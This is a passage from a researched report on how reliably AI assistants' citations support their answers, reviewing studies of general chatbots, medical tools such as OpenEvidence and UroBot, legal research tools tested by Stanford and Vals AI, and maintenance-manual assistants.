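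Accuracy scores depend heavily on whether they count only the citation next to a claim or any citation in the answer. Amani and colleagues studied conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and also ran controlled tests. The citation immediately after a claim supported it in only 30% to 46% of cases. Some of the remaining claims had support elsewhere among the answer's citations, others had support in pages the assistant had found but not cited, and for roughly 15% to 20% the researchers found no support in any of the pages. Only about 1% to 2% of the links were invented. For a professional who clicks the link next to a torque value or a drug dose, the figure for adjacent citations is more relevant than a score that also counts citations elsewhere in the answer.

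Seo and colleagues' results fall between these extremes. Across their ten models, 30.6% of citations misrepresented the source, ranging from 12% to 45% by model. Results varied much more between companies than between models from the same company. For example, a larger Claude model represented its sources no more accurately than a smaller one. Reasoning sometimes helped. Perplexity's reasoning model misrepresented its sources in 18% of citations, compared with 34% for its standard model.

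Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all released newer models since these tests, so current assistants may score differently. The tests also used the open web. An assistant that searches only a manufacturer's manuals has fewer unsuitable pages to choose from, but it may struggle with near-identical procedures for different machines. The scores are therefore a rough guide to professional tools. Specialised studies, such as SourceCheckup in medicine and the legal research test by Magesh and colleagues, give more direct evidence.

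In early 2023, Liu, Zhang and Liang had human judges assess four AI search engines, including Bing Chat. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the engines' sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to. Later studies use different questions, judges and definitions, so comparing their figures with these would not show how much assistants have improved.

### More citations do not mean more accurate answers

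An assistant can cite sources more often than another and still be right less often. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC news stories over two weeks in February 2026. GPT-5 cited at least one source in 97.8% of its responses and answered 85.0% of questions correctly. Gemini 3 Pro cited sources in 84.7% of its responses and answered 93.7% correctly.

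Across the six chatbots, the rank correlation between citation frequency and accuracy was 0.31, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. The correlation was far from statistically significant (*p* = 0.54), but with only six chatbots, the study could easily have missed a real relationship. Even so, it shows that citation frequency is a poor basis for choosing between chatbots. The study did not measure whether the citations supported the answers, so this finding doesn't extend to citation precision.

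There is some evidence that claims supported by their citations tend to be more accurate. Amani and colleagues rated the factual accuracy of ChatGPT's claims on a scale up to 5. Claims supported by the adjacent citation averaged 3.47, while claims without support in any of the pages averaged 2.84. Support is therefore a useful sign of accuracy, though even supported claims scored well below 5 on average.

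### What a high score leaves out

None of these measures tests whether the source is right. Liu, Zhang and Liang write that "verifiability is not *factuality*". A citation to the wrong loader manual, or to a court decision that relies on an overturned precedent, can get perfect scores for precision and recall.

In about a third of the 1,497 wrong answers that Suzgun and colleagues classified, the chatbot had found a relevant source that gave different details from the BBC article. For example, one question in Hindi was about the share of the world's merchant sailors who are Indian. The BBC article gave 7%, but chatbots relied on English-language sources that put it at 10% to 12%.

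A source can also be accurate but unsuitable. Seo and colleagues scored the type of source separately and found that 27.1% of citations came from sources not credible enough for the subject, such as a personal blog cited on a medical question. Good sourcing and faithful reporting often did not go together. GPT-5 chose unsuitable sources for only 8% of its citations but misrepresented its sources in 42%. A small Claude model chose unsuitable sources for 30% and misrepresented them in 12%. On precision alone, the Claude model would score higher despite its weaker choice of sources.

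Claims supported by their citations may still not answer the question. Liu, Zhang and Liang asked Bing Chat whether cooperation or competition guides the evolution of *society*. It copied statements about *biological* evolution from its sources, which gave it high citation precision but made the answer less useful. Among the four search engines, those with higher precision tended to receive lower usefulness ratings.

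The formulas also don't measure what an answer omits. If an assistant left out the step of switching off an aircraft's power but cited every remaining step correctly, its precision and recall would both be 100%. Testing for omissions requires a list of what a good answer should contain. Hwang and colleagues describe a benchmark that includes such a test, scoring each report on the share of essential points it covers. For a repair procedure, the essential points would have to include the safety warnings, and a missing warning would have to count for more than a missing detail. The standard formulas give every claim equal weight, so an unsupported torque value lowers an assistant's score no more than an unsupported remark about when the machine went on sale.

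## How reliable are cited answers in medicine and law?

Doctors and lawyers use general chatbots as well as specialist assistants that search medical literature or court opinions. In both fields, assistants that search before answering rarely cite a source that doesn't exist, but they still cite real sources for claims those sources don't support. Researchers have seldom measured how often this happens in the specialist products that doctors use most.

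### Do medical sources support the answers that cite them?

In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe SourceCheckup, a program they built to compare a model's medical statements with the sources it cites. They asked seven models 800 questions and examined about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. When GPT-4o used web search, its sources did not support about 30% of its statements, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one unsupported statement. Across the seven models, between 50% and 90% of answers were not fully supported, and some sources contradicted the answer.

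An earlier version of the study, Wu, Wu and colleagues' *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), explains the method in detail and tested five models on 1,200 questions. GPT-4 read a web page from the Mayo Clinic (written for patients), UpToDate (a reference work for doctors) or the Reddit forum r/AskDocs, and wrote a question about it. Each model then answered the question and listed its sources. GPT-4 split each answer into separate statements, and a program downloaded the sources. GPT-4 then judged every statement against every source, so an answer with three statements and two sources produced six pairs. A statement passed if any source in the answer supported it, which is a generous rule.

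Because GPT-4 did so much of the work, the team asked doctors to check each stage. One doctor approved all 100 questions in a random sample. A doctor also confirmed that all 330 statements GPT-4 had extracted from 72 answers appeared in those answers, and found six it had missed. For the judging stage, three doctors independently assessed 284 pairs. Any two doctors agreed 83% to 88% of the time, and GPT-4 agreed with each doctor 81% to 88% of the time, about as often as the doctors agreed with one another. The doctors also reviewed 110 pairs that GPT-4 had marked as unsupported in answers from the model with web search, and agreed that 105 were unsupported.

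The earlier version also shows how much web search helps. Its models date from early 2024.

| Model | Links that opened | Statements supported | Answers fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with web search | 99% | 69% | 54% |
| GPT-4 | 69% | 42% | 23% |
| Claude 2.1 | 62% | 25% | 14% |
| Mistral Medium | 54% | 22% | 12% |
| Gemini Pro | 41% | 14% | 8% |

Search almost eliminated dead links, but three in ten statements still lacked support. Only 4% of the working links supported nothing in the answer, compared with 44% to 68% for the models without search. But the model with search made about six statements per answer and cited fewer than two pages, and Wu and colleagues suspect that it drew the unsupported statements from memory or made them up.

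Some of the gap comes from answers with no sources at all. The model with web search gave none in over 20% of its answers, even though the prompt asked for them. If those answers were about as long as the others, they would account for roughly two-thirds of its unsupported statements. Doctors can spot missing sources more easily than unsuitable ones. The 30% figure for GPT-4o in the final version may also include missing sources. If so, it overstates how often a cited page fails to support a statement.

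The type of question also mattered. The sources cited by GPT-4 with web search fully supported close to 80% of its answers to questions drawn from Mayo Clinic pages, but only about 30% of its answers to questions from the Reddit forum r/AskDocs. The forum questions were more open-ended and often needed several sources. A doctor's questions about a complicated patient are probably more like these than like questions a single page can answer.

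### Newer models and the format of the citation

A newer model doesn't necessarily cite more accurately. In *Med-V1*, Jin, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to judge whether a medical article supports a claim, then used it to compare GPT-4o with GPT-5. Both models answered 40 medical questions under seven citation instructions. Five instructions asked for full references in a standard style, such as the American Medical Association's. The other two asked only for an identifier, either a DOI (a permanent code for a publication) or the article's number in PubMed, the main database of medical research. The models appear to have written these citations from memory, so the results apply to citation without retrieval.

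The format made a large difference to whether the cited article existed. With three styles common in medicine, the researchers could match 61% to 83% of references to an article in PubMed. With the APA and MLA styles, which are more common in other subjects, they could match only 45% to 50%. Most of the DOIs were invalid. (The researchers treated every failed match as a fabrication, although some may have been real references with a mistake in them.)

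Every PubMed number the models cited belonged to a real article, but the article did not support the claim in 96% of cases for GPT-4o and 86% for GPT-5. PubMed numbers its articles in sequence, so an invented number will usually belong to a real article. Software that checked only whether the article existed would therefore have missed all of these errors. In one case, GPT-5 cited an article about imaging in keyhole surgery for a claim about emollients (skin moisturisers).

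With the five standard styles, the two models did about equally badly. Among references that matched a real article, 43% to 56% of GPT-4o's and 45% to 53% of GPT-5's did not support the claim, depending on the style. GPT-5 was clearly better only with DOIs, where its rate was 47.5%, compared with more than 80% for GPT-4o. GPT-5 also averaged 19 to 36 claims per answer, compared with 5 to 7 for GPT-4o and about 10 for human experts. A doctor would therefore have more to check in a GPT-5 answer, and on average at most 8 claims per answer had support.

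These failure rates are probably too high, because Jin and colleagues gave the judge only each article's title and abstract. A claim supported only by a table inside the article would have failed. They also ran the judge on about 57,000 citations from published clinical guidelines, and it rated 54% of them as supported. Guideline authors presumably cite more accurately than that, so much of the apparent failure in both cases may come from the method.

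The judge flagged about 5% of the guidelines' citations as contradicting the source. Two reviewers examined 100 of these and confirmed 32, which suggests that very roughly 1.5% of guideline citations contradict the article they cite. One guideline said that exercise before knee replacement improved physical function 12 weeks after surgery, but the cited trial had found no lasting benefit.

*Med-V1* suggests that moving from GPT-4o to GPT-5 would not, by itself, have fixed the problem of references written from memory, though OpenAI has since released several stronger models. The paper doesn't update SourceCheckup's 30% figure, because that figure describes a model with web search.

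### OpenEvidence: real references, little evidence of support

OpenEvidence, an assistant whose maker claims roughly 650,000 US doctors as users, searches medical literature before it answers. In *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) gave it 150 standardised prompts and examined all 4,979 citations in its answers. They confirmed none as fabricated and found attribution errors in three abstracts. Most of the references were recent and came from high-impact journals. If the citations were independent, finding no confirmed fabrications would mean the true fabrication rate is very likely below 0.06%.

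This is strong evidence that the references exist, but Lotan and colleagues say they did not assess whether the references support the answers. The answers averaged about 33 citations each, so even at one minute per citation, a doctor would need more than half an hour to check a single answer.

Other studies give some idea of the errors that the audit could not detect. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review of research up to January 2026, found 11 studies and reached the same conclusion about fabrication. It also reports that OpenEvidence sometimes cited the right article but misinterpreted it. The tool did best on structured questions that a guideline covers, and its accuracy varied in complex cases. The reviewers consider the evidence thin for a product with so many users. The company also updates OpenEvidence continuously, so a test result may describe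 a version that no longer exists.

In *Promise or Precaution*, 11 clinicians in six countries searched OpenEvidence for ten common conditions and rated the results. They judged about 88% of searches completely or almost entirely accurate, but gave a lower score, 75%, for argument and evidence. Searches from the United States matched management guidelines better than searches from elsewhere. The clinicians also wrote the study and made only 80 evaluations, so the results are closer to impressions than measurements. They are consistent with the review, though, since the clinicians rated the answers higher than the evidence behind them.

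Researchers also disagree about whether specialist tools are more accurate than general ones. UBC Wiki's *Open Evidence* describes a comparison in which leading general models beat clinical AI tools in all three evaluations. Simon Spichak, a correspondent for the medical publisher JMIR, reports that a study with this result caused heated debate. He also reports that the field lacks both independent evaluations and data on whether any of these tools improve patients' outcomes. A ranking by accuracy would not show how often each tool's references support its answers.

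Restricted access is one obstacle to checking how reliable cited answers are. UBC Wiki quotes Michelle Kraft, a medical librarian, who could not use OpenEvidence because she had no NPI, the identification number that US health professionals hold. Librarians are trained to judge medical sources, but Kraft could not assess the ones OpenEvidence used or help doctors get the full text.

Developers have more access, but they don't always look for unsupported claims. *Using generative artificial intelligence to build trustworthy point of care decision support* (Eisenberg, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) describes the development of Dyna AI, which answers from the medical reference work DynaMed. In the first phase, 357 testers ran 15,590 searches, and reviewers found 130 potentially harmful answers, fewer than one in 100. But the reviewers looked only at the riskiest of the answers that testers had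 flagged. They would have missed any harmful answer that seemed reasonable to the tester, so the true number is probably higher. A journal stopped considering the paper in November 2026.

### UroBot: page-level citations in a controlled trial

UroBot answers urology questions from retrieved documents and is built so that users can check its answers. Beside each claim, it cites the relevant subsection and page of a guideline and shows a preview of the text. *Enhancing clinicians' trust in large language models via transparent source attribution* (2026) reports a trial in which UroBot's developers asked 30 urologists to compare it with ChatGPT, a general chatbot, on ten cancer cases.

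| What the urologists rated | UroBot | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendation | 73% | 50% |
| Source attribution | 74% | 30% |
| Verifiable sources | 84% | 35% |

In the urology study, 28% of ChatGPT's citations pointed to sources that were outdated or did not exist, and 83% did not name a specific section. A urologist who wanted to check a recommendation might have had to search a whole guideline.

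UroBot's references all gave the subsection and page, which made its answers easier to check, but about a quarter of its recommendations were not correct. The verifiability rating shows only that the urologists thought they could check a source, not that they opened it and caught a mistake.

UroBot differed from ChatGPT in what it searched, how it cited and whether it showed a preview, and the trial can't separate the effects of these differences on the improvement. The trial also used only ten cases. Having 30 doctors rate each one makes the ratings more reliable but doesn't show how UroBot would handle other cancers or other patients. UroBot's developers also ran the trial themselves.

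### The Stanford test of legal research tools

The best-known evidence in law comes from Magesh and colleagues, mostly at Stanford. They tested three specialist tools: Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. Thomson Reuters owns the last two. They also tested GPT-4 without search for comparison.

The researchers publicly registered their 202 questions in March 2024, before running the test, so they couldn't choose questions after seeing which ones the tools got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, some of them from bar exam preparation material. Another 70 depended on the jurisdiction or the date. Thirty asked for simple facts, such as which judge wrote an opinion. The remaining 22 contained a false premise, such as a request for a case establishing that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight that would otherwise fall on someone's solar panels.

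Legal experts scored every answer. They called an answer accurate if it was correct and cited valid authority for its main points, and incomplete if the tool refused to answer or gave no authority. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. Another reviewer, using only the written criteria, rescored 48 of the answers and gave the same label 85% of the time.

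The last column below divides the hallucinated answers by the accurate and hallucinated answers together, leaving out the incomplete ones.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, among complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | about 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | about 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | over 17% | about half |

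All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4. In the fourth column, Ask Practical Law AI looks as safe as Lexis+ AI only because it so often gave no usable answer. When it gave one, it was wrong about as often as it was right.

Westlaw's tool also wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave it more chances to make a mistake. If errors occur at a constant rate per word, the chance of at least one error in a Lexis+ AI answer would rise from 17% to 1 − 0.83^(350/219), or about 26%, if the answer were as long as Westlaw's. Length would then explain a little over half of the gap between the two tools' error rates.

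Most of the published examples behind the 17% to 33% range involve real cases. The tools struggled to tell what a court decided, who was speaking, and which court had more authority, which law students learn to do early. People often misread the range. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026), for example, describes it as the share of responses with fabricated citations.

In one answer, Westlaw's tool wrote that a court had recognised the property rights of players in the online game *Second Life*, when the court had only described an announcement by the defendant, the company that runs the game. In another, it wrote that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed the US Supreme Court on a question of federal law, which no state court can do. Lexis+ AI cited *People v. Lopez* in support of an earlier decision that *Lopez* had overturned. When asked about notable opinions by Judge Luther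 A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it named a real case in which another judge wrote the opinion.

The tools also gave some very good answers. When one question relied on a time limit that Congress had since clarified, Lexis+ AI explained the mistake and cited the updated law. The tools were most accurate on questions with false premises, which are designed to trick a model, and less accurate on the kinds of question that lawyers normally ask.

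### The vendors' objections

Thomson Reuters objected that the researchers had tested the wrong product. The first version of the study, released in May 2024, covered Ask Practical Law AI but not Westlaw's general research tool. LawNext, a legal technology news site, explained that Practical Law is a collection of how-to guides, templates and checklists, so an assistant that searches only those will often find nothing about case law. The researchers had also quoted a Thomson Reuters executive's claim that retrieval reduces hallucinations "to nearly zero" without mentioning that he was talking about the Westlaw tool.

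In one of the study's examples, Ask Practical Law AI accepted the false premise that Justice Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell*, the Supreme Court's same-sex marriage case. When a law firm's head of knowledge services put the same question to the Westlaw tool, it correctly replied that she had not dissented.

The researchers answered that they had asked for access to the Westlaw tool three times without getting it. Thomson Reuters provided access soon after the study came out, and the researchers ran the questions again. LawNext's *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024) reports that the Westlaw tool gave more than twice as many accurate answers as the product tested first, but also hallucinated almost twice as often. Thomson Reuters replied that its internal tests showed a lower hallucination rate, according to LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?*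 (2026).

LexisNexis objected to how the researchers counted errors. Its chief product officer told LawNext that the researchers had taken "a wider position on what constitutes a hallucination" and that the company's own analysis found a much lower rate of hallucination. He also pointed out that the tests came before an upgrade in late April 2024. But in *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, LexisNexis promoted the finding that its tool was accurate more than three times as often as Ask Practical Law AI, a comparison that critics had called unfair.

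The objection about the product was sound, and the second test addressed it. The objection about counting is weaker, because lawyers need to know whether the assistant describes a case correctly, and a count of invented cases doesn't measure that. The companies' internal figures don't settle the dispute, because neither company published the tests behind them.

The best reason to be cautious about the study is now its age. LLRX notes that it covers neither Protégé, which LexisNexis released in January 2025, nor the version of CoCounsel that Thomson Reuters released in August 2025. The 17% and 33% figures describe products from spring 2024, and current versions could be considerably better.

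### Legal tests since 2024

LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) describes the results of the main later benchmark, published by Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems. Three legal research tools, ChatGPT and a group of lawyers answered the same 210 questions, and evaluators from law firms and universities scored the answers without knowing who or what had written them.

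| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Counsel Stack | 81% |
| Alexi | 80% |
| ChatGPT | 80% |
| Midpage | 79% |
| Lawyers | 71% |

Unlike the Stanford test, this one also scored lawyers for comparison. They were wrong more often than an assistant that is wrong a fifth of the time, and they took about 23 minutes per question. The lawyers still did better than the AI tools in roughly a third of the categories, especially where they had to reconcile conflicting authorities. All the AI tools did worse on questions that covered several states, scoring 11 points lower on average than on questions about one.

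Specialist tools did score higher on their sources. Vals scored whether each answer cited reliable, relevant and authoritative material, and the three legal tools averaged 76% against ChatGPT's 70%. The scores don't measure what share of claims the sources support, so they can't show whether misgrounded claims have become less common since 2024.

The benchmark also has no results for the three largest platforms. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not take part, and vLex withdrew before publication, arguing that the test did not suit tools made for large organisations. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took the test but then did not want its results published. LexisNexis had also pulled out of the first Vals benchmark in February 2025. According to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025),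 the company said an upgrade had made the analysis out of date. When vendors can withhold results, the published scores may overstate how well the market as a whole performs.

The remaining evidence on the leading products comes from users and courts. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a study of public defenders' views, one lawyer complained that the Westlaw and Lexis assistants "often cite to cases that do not stand for the principles" in the answer. For example, an assistant asked whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence might describe a split among the courts and cite a case that mentions no such split. In April 2026, a federal appeals court found false quotations from real cases in a brief that a lawyer's staff had prepared with CoCounsel (*United States v. Farris*). These reports show that misgrounded claims continued after the 2024 products, but not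 how common they are now.

### Why invented sources became rare and misgrounded claims did not

An assistant can check whether a document exists by looking it up in a database. For example, LexisNexis says that its tool links a citation only when it can match it to the company's own collection, so a citation without a link is a warning. Deciding whether the document supports a claim takes interpretation, and the assistants make many of their mistakes at this step.

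Without search, better models still invent citations. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites research on eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of hallucinated citations did not consistently fall. GPT-5.1 produced them more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. *Med-V1* likewise found that GPT-5 and GPT-4o invented references at similar rates. This lack of consistent improvement may help explain why invented cases keep reaching the courts. A public tracker cited in *Commit or Abstain?* lists 2,203 court matters in which AI hallucinations played a part. More than half (1,264) date from 2026, though part of that growth must come from wider use of AI.

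Retrieval doesn't fully prevent fabrication, because a model can still invent the contents of a real source. Westlaw's tool made up a paragraph of the real bankruptcy rules, and the brief in *Farris* contained false quotations from real opinions. Searching the source for the quoted words would catch both errors, but checking only that the source exists would not.

Automated checks of what sources mean are improving but still unreliable. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) planted errors in 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs and asked five models to find them. GPT-5, which could look things up in several steps, found 84% of the errors. Together with its F1 score of 55%, that implies a precision of about 41%, so roughly six in ten of its warnings were false. It needed about 15 steps per excerpt, and all five models had trouble with subtler errors. A lawyer using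 such a checker would still have to read the sources to tell which warnings were right and to find the errors it missed.

Law and medicine also differ in what it means for a source to support a claim. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a legal source supports a proposition only for a particular jurisdiction, date and stage of proceedings. The Stanford researchers applied a similar standard, so an answer that accurately quoted a case from the wrong state could count as a hallucination. SourceCheckup checked only whether the source's text contained the statement, so an answer that accurately repeated an outdated treatment guideline would pass.

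For a doctor, that omission can matter as much as a misquotation. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article about health misinformation, distinguishes whether a source supports a claim from whether it is adequate for the user's situation, which depends on factors such as the study's design, age and participants. A trial in healthy adults might fully support a statement about a drug's dose but still be a poor guide to treating a child with kidney disease.

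SourceCheckup's 30% and Westlaw's 33% are therefore not directly comparable, because the medical figure is a share of statements and the legal figure is a share of whole answers. Counted by answer, GPT-4o's failure rate was nearly half. But the legal figure also includes outdated and inapplicable authority, which the medical figure ignores, and a medical statement that lacks support can still be true.

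## How reliable are cited answers in equipment maintenance?

Researchers have studied cited answers much less in maintenance than in medicine or law. Nobody appears to have independently tested a commercial maintenance assistant, as the Stanford team did with legal research tools. Most studies test the researchers' own prototypes, usually on questions that a language model wrote. In these tests, the prototypes usually find the right page, but their answers are less reliable, and they have the most difficulty with diagrams.

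Vendors sound more confident. VSight claims in *What is retrieval augmented generation* that every statement can carry a citation to a page, section or video timestamp, and that the system does not invent an answer when the documents don't contain one. But the assistant that made up the Cessna antenna procedure also worked from retrieved pages, so retrieval alone doesn't always prevent invented answers.

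### What makes maintenance documents hard

Maintenance manuals change, and each applies only to certain machines. Ha and colleagues note that developers have to process a manual again after each revision. Otherwise the assistant will cite instructions the manufacturer has replaced. Serial numbers matter too. In the example of the two loaders, an exact citation led to the wrong torque.

The information for one job may also be spread over several documents. *Beyond Maintenance Manual Multimodal RAG* (Ha and Islam, 2026) describes an assistant that suggests tools as well as procedures for work on a Lycoming aircraft engine. The engine manual includes a step for removing a bolt, but the bolt's size is in a separate parts catalogue. The two documents use different figure names, so the researchers had to match many parts by hand. They also needed a published sizing table to find that a 3/8-inch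 bolt takes a 9/16-inch wrench. An answer about which wrench to use would therefore need to cite the manual, the catalogue and the sizing table.

Page breaks can separate a warning from the step it applies to. In the Cessna manual, the procedure for one avionics unit begins on page 333, stops for two pages of figures and continues on page 336, which has a caution about installing the unit. When Ha and colleagues asked for that caution, the search returned page 333 but missed page 336, because it treats every page as a separate document. The engine assistant's procedure for removing a cylinder also left out steps on the following page, but its list of hand tools was correct, which could make the answer look complete.

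Even an accurate reference can be hard to follow. When asked about the weatherstrip on the cabin door, the assistant correctly pointed to Figure 201, View B-B, "on the first image". But every chapter of the Cessna manual has its own Figure 201, and the assistant didn't give the section number, so a technician with only the written answer would not know which one to open. "The first image" helps only if the screen shows the retrieved pages in order.

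Software can also introduce errors when it reads tables and scanned drawings. Kumar, Motiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Enginuity*, collected diagrams and parts tables from ten US military repair manuals. Conventional character-recognition software made too many mistakes on the tables, so they used Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead. In a sample of 50 tables, it transcribed 819 of 830 items correctly, but seven tables contained at least one error. On the drawings, conventional software found only 1.2% of the numbered parts.

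### Can assistants find the right page?

Ha and colleagues tested their search on 400 questions about the Cessna manual. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the questions, and two maintenance researchers and two certified technicians reviewed them. The table shows how often the search found the relevant pages.

| Type of question | Found with the first result | Found in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Specifications | 78% | 100% |
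| Cautions and safety | 78% | 95% |
| Procedures | 74% | 95% |
| Diagrams | 47% | 84% |

The search did worst on diagrams because they contain few words to match. For example, it failed to find a drawing of a navigation sensor because the page's title was "Forward Avionics Equipment Installation" and the drawing didn't name the sensor.

Technicians' real questions are probably harder than these test questions. Questions written from a manual tend to share its wording, which makes the right page easier to find. One test question asked for the figure that shows the weatherstrip, "including the 0.25-inch notch location at the door low point", but a technician who already knew about the notch would have little need to ask.

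Jo's search tool for aircraft tasks put the right task in its top five results 92% of the time, but this figure measures only retrieval. The tool's main advantage over keyword search was in handling typing errors. On maintenance manual questions without errors, keyword search had a top-five success rate of 88%, close to the tool's 92%. With errors, the rate was 63% for keyword search and 89% for the tool.

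Jo also tested the tool with ten licensed technicians from a Korean airline. Each received the official titles of ten tasks, put them into everyday language and searched in both English and Korean. The right task was in the top ten results in 179 of 197 searches, or 91%. The success rate was lower in Korean (86%) than in English (96%), partly because technicians mix Korean terms with borrowed English ones.

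The searches took 18 seconds on average, including opening the manual to check the result. The technicians estimated that their usual methods took about six minutes, and had taken about 15 minutes when they were juniors. The actual time saved could be smaller, since the estimates came from memory and the test took place in a lab with a mock-up of the airline's viewer.

The technicians also knew which task they were looking for, so they could easily recognise it in the results. Someone diagnosing an unfamiliar fault might follow a similar task by mistake. The study doesn't show how often that would happen.

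Some of the failures came from workshop shorthand. One technician typed "l2 ceiling pnl remove", where "l2" means the second door on the left, but the manual calls the task "Aft Entry Ceiling Panel Removal". The tool also performed poorly on cleaning tasks with nearly identical titles but different steps, because it indexes only headings and titles.

### Why the aircraft system opens the certified page

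Jo designed the tool around a rule that technicians must read the certified manual itself, even if a generated version would mean the same thing. Its language model only reorders task titles and does not receive the procedures. If the model's output is unusable, the tool keeps the original search order. The technician can preview text extracted from the manual, then use the task's identifier to open the procedure in the official viewer.

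The model can therefore put the wrong task first, but it can't change a torque value, leave out a warning or invent a step. The index also needs updating less often, because the viewer supplies the full text and titles change less often than procedures.

The technician still has to read and interpret the procedure. The tool won't combine information from a manual and a parts catalogue or explain an unclear step, and those are two of the main reasons to want a written answer.

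### Are the written answers correct?

Ha and colleagues compared 100 of their assistant's answers with reference answers and found an average similarity of 87%. The method compares the meanings of individual words, so an answer with one wrong number could still score well, and the 87% is not an accuracy rate. The assistant's correct answer about the torque of a half-inch fitting scored just below the average.

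In *Cross-Format Retrieval-Augmented Generation in XR with LLMs for Context-Aware Maintenance Assistance*, Nagy, Spyridis and Argyriou (2025) measured whether answers were correct and complete. They tested eight models on questions whose answers were in PDF documents, in data tables, or in both, running each model 50 times per category. GPT-4o-mini succeeded 94% of the time with documents, 98% with tables and 93% when it needed both. Llama 3 succeeded 97% of the time with documents, but 66% of its answers were wrong when it had to combine the two sources. A repair question can require both sources, for example when the procedure is in a manual and the part number is in a spreadsheet.

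These models are old, and current ones would probably do better. Running a model many times shows how consistent it is, but gives little evidence of how it would handle other questions. Nagy and colleagues did not check citations.

Retrieved text can even make answers worse. Lukens, Bishof and colleagues tested this in *An Evaluation Framework for Fault Diagnosis Using Technical Manuals in Retrieval-Augmented LLMs*, presented at a 2025 conference of the Prognostics and Health Management Society, whose field is predicting and diagnosing equipment failures. They used a 1998 Army truck manual that lists 224 faults. GPT-4.1 wrote 300 complaints a driver might make, such as "a lot of water comes out when draining air tanks", and each system suggested possible faults from the manual's list.

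| System | Suggestions included the right fault |
|---|---|
| Search alone | 86% |
| GPT-3.5 without passages from the manual | 70% |
| GPT-3.5 with passages from the manual, three versions | 57% to 64% |

In about 17% of cases, search alone and the model alone both found the right fault, but at least two of the three combined versions missed it. The test favoured search because GPT-4.1 had written the complaints from the manual's text. The model did better when a complaint's wording differed from the manual's. For example, it connected a temperature gauge "in the red zone" with the fault "Engine Overheats", while search suggested other faults involving temperature. GPT-3.5 was outdated by 2025, so a newer model might make better use of the passages.

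Lukens and colleagues also found that an AI judge overrated the three combined versions. It marked them as including the right fault in 85% to 89% of cases, about 25 percentage points too high. A company that tested its own assistant with such a judge could greatly overestimate the assistant's accuracy.

### Do the sources support the answers?

One way to keep an answer faithful to the manual is to have software copy it from the manual instead of having a model write it. *SEBRAG* (Signé, Belkacem and colleagues, 2025) had a model name a document and the positions of the first and last words to copy, and software then copied the text. Models are bad at counting words, so the researchers numbered every word in the passages. When they told the models exactly which phrase to copy, numbering raised one model's success rate from 6% to 76% and another's from 3% to 59%.

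The researchers then asked 100 questions about a light aircraft's manual. Copying raised an automated score for consistency with the retrieved text from 0.84 to 0.94 for one model and from 0.79 to 0.93 for the other. But copied text will nearly always agree with its source, even when it doesn't answer the question. One model's copied answers resembled the reference answers less closely than its ordinary ones did, and the other model's results were mixed. Signé and colleagues also note that when the search misses the right passage, the model still has to copy something, so the user may receive a genuine but irrelevant quotation.

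Rasaq, Siddula and colleagues (2026), in *Edge-Deployed Generative Language-Based Retrieval for Aerospace Asset Health Management*, came closest to measuring citation support. Their assistant runs offline on a small computer and answers questions about 50 airworthiness directives, which are orders from the US aviation regulator to correct unsafe conditions. On average, the retrieved text supported 83% of the assistant's statements, so roughly one in six lacked support.

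This figure is only a rough guide, because the paper shows six example questions and doesn't state how many questions the average covers. The figure also measures how well all the retrieved text together supports the answers, so it doesn't show whether a link beside a particular claim would lead to the right passage.

The examples show that an assistant can mix up similar directives. Asked how to deal with fibreglass insulation catching fire, the assistant on the small computer recommended rerouting wires and fitting protective sleeving, while on a laptop it recommended reworking or replacing air ducts. The researchers report that one answer to this question had merged repairs from several related directives. Even if each repair were cited accurately, the combination might not be right for any one aircraft.

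The measure doesn't penalise omissions, as another example shows. For seats whose backs could rotate, the laptop's answer was to inspect the retaining pins and reorient them if necessary, within 30 days. The small computer's answer was to reorient a retaining pin, with no mention of the inspection or the deadline.

The table summarises what each test measured. None of them checked individual citations the way SourceCheckup did.

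| Test | Retrieval | Correct answers | Support from sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ha and colleagues | Yes | Only similarity to a reference answer | No |
| Jo | Yes | No, the tool writes no answers | No |
| Nagy and colleagues | No | Yes | No |
| Lukens and colleagues | Yes, for search alone | Yes, for diagnosing faults | No |
| Signé and colleagues | No | Only similarity to a reference answer | Consistency with the retrieved text |
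| Rasaq and colleagues | No | No overall score | Yes, from the retrieved text as a whole |

### How well do models read diagrams?

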